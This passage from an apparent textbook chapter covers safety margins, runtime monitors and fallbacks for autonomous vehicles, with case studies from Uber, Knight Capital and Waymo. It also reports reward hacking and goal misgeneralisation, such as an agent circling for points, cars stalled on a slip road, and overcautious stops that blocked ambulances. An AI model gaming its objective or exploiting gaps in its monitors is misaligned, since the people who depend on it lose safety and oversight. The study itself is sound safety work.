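Suppose the shuttle predicts where pedestrians will be half a second later, and its designers record 999 prediction errors. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 990th, say 0.8 m, as the safety margin. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it has at least a 99% chance of being 0.8 m or less. In general, for n recorded errors and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

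The 99% applies to a single prediction. If the shuttle makes one at each of the 5,000 steps in a trip, the pedestrian could stray outside the margin 50 times. For a guarantee about whole trips, the designers can record only the largest error on each trip and sort those. To limit failures to one trip in 200,000, as in the crash target from the section on rewards, they would then need 199,999 recorded trips, or about a million kilometres of driving.

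The guarantee no longer holds when new errors don't resemble the recorded ones. Snow, a new camera or a different route can cause this, and so can the margin itself. If a wider margin makes the shuttle slow earlier, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of it, which they did not do when the designers collected the data. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* also warns that such guarantees can weaken when successive errors are related, as they are when the shuttle tracks one unpredictable child for several seconds.

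Even a valid guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose 9% of the shuttle's predictions concern people outside a school. If the margin is large enough for 99.9% of predictions elsewhere but only 90% at the school, the overall figure is still 99%. The designers can calculate a separate margin for the school if they have enough data from there.

Engineers may also want to reduce a margin after a good record in service. If they check the results every day and cut the margin the first time the results look good, they will sometimes act on a lucky streak. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) addresses this with *e-values*, which measure the evidence against a claim, such as "this smaller margin fails too often". If the claim is true, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often they check. The paper's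 tests include a simulated robot that drives down a corridor between cones, with candidate margins from 30% to 90% of the full 2 cm.

None of these methods covers a person the sensors miss entirely, because the shuttle makes no prediction for that person and so records no error. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a robot safety filter whose guarantee holds only if other parts of the system correctly identify the safe area.

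### The cost of caution

A larger margin makes the shuttle less likely to hit a pedestrian but can make it more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose the shuttle and a car 8 m behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² for a pedestrian who was never going to cross, the car would need a gap of 10.8 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs only 3.4 m. A margin that makes the shuttle slow down early and gently may therefore be safer than one that triggers an emergency stop.

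Needless stops can outnumber useful ones because most people near a road never step into it. Suppose one in 10,000 pedestrians steps out in front of the shuttle. If the shuttle's safety margin makes it brake for 1% of the others, it makes about 100 needless stops for every necessary one. If each stop also alerts a remote supervisor, the supervisor will soon learn to expect false alarms and may be slow to respond to a real one. TCAS has a similar problem, because most of its alerts occur during normal flight.

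Large gaps also reduce how much traffic a road can carry. If every vehicle is 5 m long, travels at 10 m/s and keeps the 12.7 m gap calculated above, a lane carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour. If they keep 18.9 m in case the vehicle ahead stops dead, it carries about 1,500. Other drivers may also pull into the longer gaps, and the shuttle then has to brake to restore them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. For example, they say a car that changes lanes only if nobody else will have to adjust their speed would be far too cautious in most societies.

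A small increase in a margin can stop the vehicle altogether. If the shuttle is 2.1 m wide and has 4 m of space beside a parked van, it can pass with 0.95 m on each side. If the required margin is 1 m, it needs 4.1 m and waits until somebody moves the van. The camera, prediction and steering teams may cause this without noticing if each adds a little extra in case the others have made a mistake.

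Designers can avoid some of these drawbacks by using large margins only where an error would do the most harm. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) makes a robot keep farther from people than from walls. In a space enclosed by three walls and a person, the robot shifted about 32 cm away from the person, but barely shifted when it treated people and walls alike. The shuttle could likewise pass closer to a parked van than to a cyclist, but the van also needs a wide margin if a passenger might open its door.

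## Runtime monitors and fallback actions

A safety margin helps only if some part of the system acts before the margin runs out. Nobody can prove that a large neural network will always act in time, so designers often add two simpler components. A *runtime monitor* checks the system while it operates, and a *fallback* takes over when the main system is late, produces an uncertain output or is about to break a limit.

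### The Simplex design

The classic arrangement is *Simplex*, which dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts:

- The **advanced controller** does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The **baseline controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
- The **decision module** monitors the system and switches between the two controllers.

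In the shuttle, the advanced controller could be the neural network that drives the route, and the baseline controller could be a short program that brakes along the planned path. That program cannot pass a parked van or find the terminus, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

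A safety filter changes the agent's command as little as possible, whereas Simplex hands over control completely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes Simplex as suitable for real-time systems with limited computing power, partly because safety filters can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth).

### Switching in time

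*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and as *recoverable* if the backup, starting from there, can stay within the limits from then on. A shuttle travelling at 10 m/s with a broken-down lorry 5 m ahead is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. But the shuttle needs 12.5 m to stop, so the state is not recoverable, and switching to the backup would be too late to prevent a collision.

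The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable. Because it checks only once per time step, it also has to allow for the furthest the state could move before the next check. For a shuttle approaching a stationary obstacle at a steady speed v, this adds one step of travel, vΔt, to the stopping distance from the previous section. The monitor should switch when

gap < vΔt + vτ + v²/(2b)

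where τ and b are now the backup's latency and braking rate. At 10 m/s, with a step of 0.1 seconds and a latency of 0.2 seconds, the monitor should switch when the gap falls below 1 + 2 + 12.5 = 15.5 m.

This rule ignores what the advanced controller is doing. If the shuttle is already braking at full force 15 m from the lorry, the monitor takes over anyway. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts the state one step after the advanced controller's command, and switches to the backup only if that state is outside the safe region. The backup then keeps control for a minimum time so that the system can settle. Without this minimum, the shuttle could brake until the gap was just large enough, accelerate, and brake again a moment later.

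The hardest part is working out which states are recoverable. A formula can identify them when the only obstacle is a stationary lorry, but not at a junction full of cyclists. If the designers count too few states as recoverable, the shuttle stops needlessly, and if they count too many, it stops too late.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. A shuttle could, for example, compute a complete stopping manoeuvre at every step and let the neural network continue only if that manoeuvre passed the check. Otherwise, the shuttle would carry out the last manoeuvre that had passed. This lets designers use a more capable backup, even a neural network that occasionally proposes unsafe commands, but the check now has to finish on time.

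### When the monitor is late or wrong

In Simplex, the monitor and the backup are the components that must meet the hard deadline. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, so it is lost if an operating system fault crashes either one.

As a precaution, designers can build brakes that engage automatically unless they keep receiving an all-clear signal from the monitor. If the brakes wait 0.3 seconds before engaging, to allow for an occasional lost message, the shuttle can travel 3 m unmonitored instead of 1 m, which raises the switching distance from 15.5 m to 17.5 m.

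A monitor that runs on time can still be wrong. If it relies on the same image-processing software as the neural network, both will miss a child that the software fails to detect. A separate sensor helps, but it adds false alarms. A monitor that wrongly raises the alarm on one check in 1,000 would stop the shuttle five times per trip on average.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to one in a billion if the errors were independent, but it would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, or 2 m of travel. But a reflection that fools a sensor once will probably still fool it a tenth of a second later. Designers may then be tempted to wait longer, and each extra second adds another 10 m of travel.

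### The system that pulls fighter jets up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no machine learning, has flown in American F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives this manoeuvre as an example of a Simplex safety controller.

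Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was near would disrupt their missions. Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a *nuisance*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have acted. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that researchers agree a good intervention should be "timely and aggressive".

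A simple calculation shows why the two go together. Suppose a jet is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30°, so it loses 100 m of height per second. It takes one second to roll upright and then curves upwards with acceleration a, along a circle of radius 200²/a. The height it needs is

height = 100 + (200²/a) × (1 − cos 30°)

With an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, this distance is 234 m. With 20 m/s² it is 368 m, so the system has to step in 1.3 seconds earlier, when the pilot may be about to pull up anyway. A harder recovery therefore lets the system wait longer and interfere with the pilot less.

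In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, a count that doesn't include needless interventions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a case in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright. AFRL also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and it estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

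The shuttle could not copy this rule directly because pedestrians, unlike mapped terrain, move. A late, violent recovery is also acceptable for a pilot strapped into a seat, but it would make standing passengers fall.

### Braking withheld in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how developers can disable a fallback because they fear false alarms.

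| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
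| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator, who was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, got no alert when the delay began.

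After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed and severity of a crash.

The car was roughly 22 m away when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have helped only a little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit or fixed the software that failed to predict her path.

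Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. After the crash, Uber made both available again and changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when it couldn't avoid a crash.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator wasn't watching the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

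### Forty-five minutes without a stop

The trading firm Knight Capital also relied on people to notice a failure. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm updated the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges in July 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers, leaving old, disused code on it. On 1 August, new orders activated that code, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold.

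The program made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

The account that collected Knight's unexplained trades had a $2 million limit that could have triggered a fallback, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The firm's main risk-monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to know them. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy.

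Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

The SEC notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and that it had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned. A monitor that made this comparison could have stopped new orders automatically. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought, but its losses would have been far smaller.

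### Stop or pull over?

Stopping is a good fallback for a trading program that sends too many orders. A vehicle that stops on a road can block other people, but moving out of their way has its own risks. Either choice prioritizes some outcomes over others, so a fallback has an objective even if nobody writes it as a formula.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it as it tried to pull over after a collision. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Pulling over keeps the road clear and is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the car should have stayed still. A fallback of this kind needs to keep the car still unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath.

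On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases the assistants had too many requests to answer promptly, and cars caused trouble by waiting at junctions.

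Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Even so, the stopped cars did harm that collision counts don't include. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car decides independently. When dozens of vehicles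 use this fallback at once, they can close a street, even though a single stopped shuttle may be harmless.

### What a remote person can decide in time

Remote assistance works only if the vehicle can wait safely for an answer. Suppose an assistant needs 15 seconds to connect to the shuttle, understand the scene and reply. The table shows which decisions the assistant could make with that delay, assuming the shuttle travels at 10 m/s when it is moving.

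| Decision | Time available | Can the assistant decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to brake for a child who steps out 15 m ahead | 0.25 s, including latency | No |
| How to pass a van that blocks the lane 100 m ahead | About 9 s before the shuttle must brake | Only if it slows down or stops first |
| Whether to cross the centre line after stopping behind the van | Perhaps a minute, until traffic builds up | Yes |
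| How to leave a junction where the shuttle has stopped | Until an ambulance needs the space | Only if the reply is reliably quick |
| Whether to suspend the service as a storm approaches | Minutes to hours | Yes |

The Tempe operator was sitting in the car, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact left her no useful time to react. An operator hundreds of kilometres away also has to wait for the video to arrive and for their reply to reach the shuttle. The shuttle therefore needs to handle urgent decisions itself and request help only after it reaches a place where it can wait.

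Staffing was a further limit in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo told city officials about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist its global fleet. The fleet has more than 2,500 vehicles, so there is roughly one assistant for every 36.

This can be enough when requests arrive at random, but a power cut makes many cars request help at once. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrived, the queue would reach 600 after ten minutes, and the next car would wait more than four minutes. Cars stuck in the resulting traffic might request help too. A bill in the California Legislature, SB 1246, called for at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. This would shorten the queue but would not help if the connection failed. CBS News attributes the stoppages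 to lost mobile service, while Waymo attributes them to the number of requests. A power cut can cause both, so the designers need a fallback for each.

According to Waymo's filing, its cars wait until an assistant answers, so this fallback has no deadline. The designers could add one, such as a minute, after which the car would treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if it was clear. If it wasn't clear, the car would pull over to the kerb if there was room. This would be riskier than waiting for an assistant who was about to reply, but safer than blocking a fire engine indefinitely.

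City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency staff called its first-responder hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests for confirmation began to surge.

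People can suspend a service in time if they learn of the problem early. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This means fewer human checks, but the thousands of crossings that day suggest that the cars seldom need them.

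These changes address only dark traffic lights, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

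## How narrow objectives fail in use

The monitors in the previous section check for late or unsafe commands, so they can easily miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal smoothly and on time. Failures of this kind have several causes, and each needs a different fix. For example, rewriting the shuttle's reward function may not help if the shuttle has never encountered a flooded road.

### Four failures and how to tell them apart

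- **An outcome left out.** The shuttle finishes its route quickly but brakes violently, because the reward has no term for comfort.
- **A loophole in what is scored.** The shuttle collects its points by circling the roundabout.
- **A goal learned differently from the one written.** The reward pays for picking up passengers at stops. Every stop on the training route has a yellow shelter, so the agent learns to pull up at yellow shelters. On a new route, it passes the waiting passengers and stops neatly beside a yellow kiosk.
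- **A situation outside the design.** A burst pipe floods the road, and neither the designers nor the training prepared the shuttle for it.

The first thing to check after a bad run is its score under the written objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses this score in a footnote to distinguish a misspecified reward from a wrongly learned goal. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well despite behaving badly, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly even under the reward used to train it.

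Further checks narrow the cause down.

| Failure | Score of the bad run | What confirms it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome left out | High | The agent did the task but harmed something that has no term | Add a term or a limit |
| Loophole | High | The agent earned its points without doing the task | Change what earns points |
| Wrong goal learned | Low | Engineers move the kiosk and the shuttle follows it | Vary the training |
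| Outside the design | Usually low | The agent acts aimlessly, or applies a rule meant for other conditions | Add a response or narrow the operating domain |

The categories overlap, since many loopholes exist because the formula omits something. For example, a shuttle that earns a point per metre would score well for driving into deep water until it stalled. A failed sensor or a late command can also lower the score, so engineers have to rule those out before concluding that the objective is at fault. These checks require the written objective and a record of the run, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system.

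### The boat that never finished

The best-known loophole comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it earned more points than it would have by racing normally.

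This is similar to the shuttle's roundabout, but the researchers used the game's own score rather than a careless formula of their own. That score works for human players because they already know that the purpose of a race is to win. The checks in the section on reward functions can catch such a loophole before training if somebody thinks to compare the score for a lap of the lagoon with the score for a finished race.

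### More capable agents can do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied when reward hacking occurs, using four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine flawed substitutes, called *proxies*, with at least one per task. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them by the true reward. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

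With five of the nine proxies, larger networks scored worse on the true reward. In four of those cases the change was sudden, because the agent switched to a different strategy above a certain network size.

| Error in the proxy | Example | Proxies that lowered the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
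| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

Among these nine proxies, measuring the wrong thing did more damage than giving the right things the wrong weights, though nine is too few to rank the errors reliably.

The blocked slip road described in the section on rewards occurred in a traffic task because the proxy was average speed rather than journey time. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged them, which can produce a higher average speed. In a made-up example, nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 24 m/s. If it stays where it is, nine travel at 30 m/s and one at zero, so the average rises to 27 m/s, but the waiting car never finishes its journey.

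Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. When Pan and colleagues let the agent control cars' acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell. More frequent testing for infection gave the pandemic agent better information but slightly lowered its true score. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both scores and then lowered the true one, even though the same proxy had done no harm when only network size changed. An operator who gives the shuttle a better camera or a larger network should therefore test its behaviour again, even if the reward function is unchanged.

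Designers can't screen out bad proxies just by checking whether they agree with the true reward on ordinary runs. In most of these tasks the two rose and fell together across runs, but the agents still found ways to raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward. Only the average-speed proxy on the slip road was negatively correlated with the true reward. A proxy has to be accurate for the highest-scoring runs, which may look nothing like the runs in the sample.

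Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 88% in the pandemic task but only 57% in one of the traffic tasks.

The results depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. Pan and colleagues describe this as a failure for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but many patients would pay for the lower risk. The slip road is a much clearer failure, since hardly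 anyone would choose a traffic system that leaves them stuck for ever.

Later researchers have used the slip road to test remedies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour, in which a car stops indefinitely and the journey times of the cars behind it grow without limit. Its experiments start from a *base policy* that imitates ordinary simulated drivers, who do merge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried their repair method, described earlier, on the average-speed reward. Both remedies need an existing policy that behaves acceptably, which is realistic for driving but less so for a task nobody has done before.

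### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail when its reward is exactly right. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had always earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals. The researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

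The raw success rate can make the problem look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the rearranged levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to estimate how often a player would pick up the coin in passing. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

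Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, which had always stood next to the coin. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. This part had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions, so engineers who inspected only the estimates would have predicted the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

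In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent looked for cheese, it kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. The amount of variety needed is therefore hard to predict.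 Designers can also vary only the features they suspect, and would have no reason to repaint a shelter if they hadn't noticed that every shelter was yellow.

The follow-up also reports that a method called ACE, which kept learning in the rearranged levels without being told its score, did pursue the coin. All these experiments used small games in which the researchers deliberately built in the ambiguity. The experiments show that the failure can happen and how to test for it, but not how often it occurs in products.

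### Ranking posts by engagement

Leaving an outcome out of the objective also affects commercial systems. A social network's ranking program is a narrow agent that decides which posts each user sees first. If it ranks them by *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies and similar reactions, it gives a furious reply the same value as a delighted one unless its objective distinguishes between them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. They compared the posts the engagement-based program selected with those users would have seen if posts were shown newest first. The program showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political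 side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the program had picked for them.

This fits the first row of the table best because the program did the job it was built for but harmed something the score did not include. For some posts, people's clicks may show what they want more accurately than their survey answers do, but a person can also stop to read an insult without being glad to have seen it.

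The researchers then examined what would happen if the program ranked posts by what users said they wanted. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but users may also have seen more posts they already agreed with. Neither objective included a term for exposure to other views. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend balancing engagement against users' stated preferences, which still requires someone to decide how much weight to give each.

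### Slowing for a flood and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This kind of recall changes how the cars operate without requiring anyone to bring them in.

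The car did notice the water, so the fault lay at least partly in what it did next. Several explanations fit:

- The software may have put too low a cost on entering deep water.
- It may have learned from shallow puddles that slowing down is always enough.
- The designers may never have settled on a response for a fast road, where a car that stops in its lane risks being hit from behind.

Waymo's engineers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the software rated stopping as worse than driving on, and what kinds of flooding it was trained and tested on. The public filing doesn't include either piece of information. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, and nothing else in the filing shows that an objective function was the cause.

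Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where floods were likely. A company can impose a restriction like this quickly, before it finds the cause, but the restriction relies on predicting where the water will be. A car that met an unexpected flood on a road that was still open might have behaved just as before. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. The Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*, quotes the company as saying it had "identified an area of improvement".

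### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past such buses. The Austin school district documented 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

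Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to clear the road because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that clearing the road no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

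This looks like two sensible aims in the wrong order, much like the badly weighted proxies in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The rule about priority vehicles was in the software before August without causing this behaviour, which began when another component changed. But the filing does not mention an objective function, and the public record does not show that one was the cause. The cars might have been following hand-written rules. Part of the problem was the software's mistaken assessment that the cars were blocking a bus, and a better prediction might have prevented the incidents without any change to the priorities.

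Some of the incidents may have had other causes from the start. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the update was completed. The Austin school district alone counted 20 by 1 December, the last of them after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

One later incident was clearly different. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a cause. The car had already stopped and flagged its uncertainty,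 so reordering its priorities could not have prevented this. It needed either a correct answer or a rule to stay put when its own cameras suggested a school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency knew about happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

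Neither the query nor the fact that most incidents came after the update establishes that the fix failed. The faulty software was in general use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. More incidents could have occurred in the longer period even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. Closer attention from schools and the press may also have brought more cases to light. But if Waymo is right that the citations stopped in March, many of the later incidents probably occurred within about four months, which included school holidays. That would suggest that the November update solved only part of the problem and that later changes solved the rest.

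Waymo could have narrowed the operating domain here too. The Austin district asked the company to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. Avoiding fast roads during floods loses few trips, but the hours the district requested total more than eight a day and include both rush hours.

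### Fewer crashes and unfamiliar mistakes

Waymo's cars had these failures even though they appear to crash much less often than human drivers. In late 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR reports that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. By the time of the flood recall, Waymo had data from 170 million driverless miles and still reported about 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

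The underlying figures are Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it uses for comparison. Even so, small errors in the method are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Serious accidents can still happen. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

The school bus incidents are consistent with a low crash rate, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled. An operator who judged the fleet by crashes alone would have seen no problem until a child was hurt. Like a reward function with a missing term, the crash rate omits behavior that matters.

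Shared software also spreads both mistakes and corrections quickly. When a human driver misunderstands the law on school buses, the mistake is limited to that driver, but one software release gave thousands of Waymo's cars the same fault within weeks. Waymo then installed the correction in all of them in 12 days, which no authority could do with human drivers.

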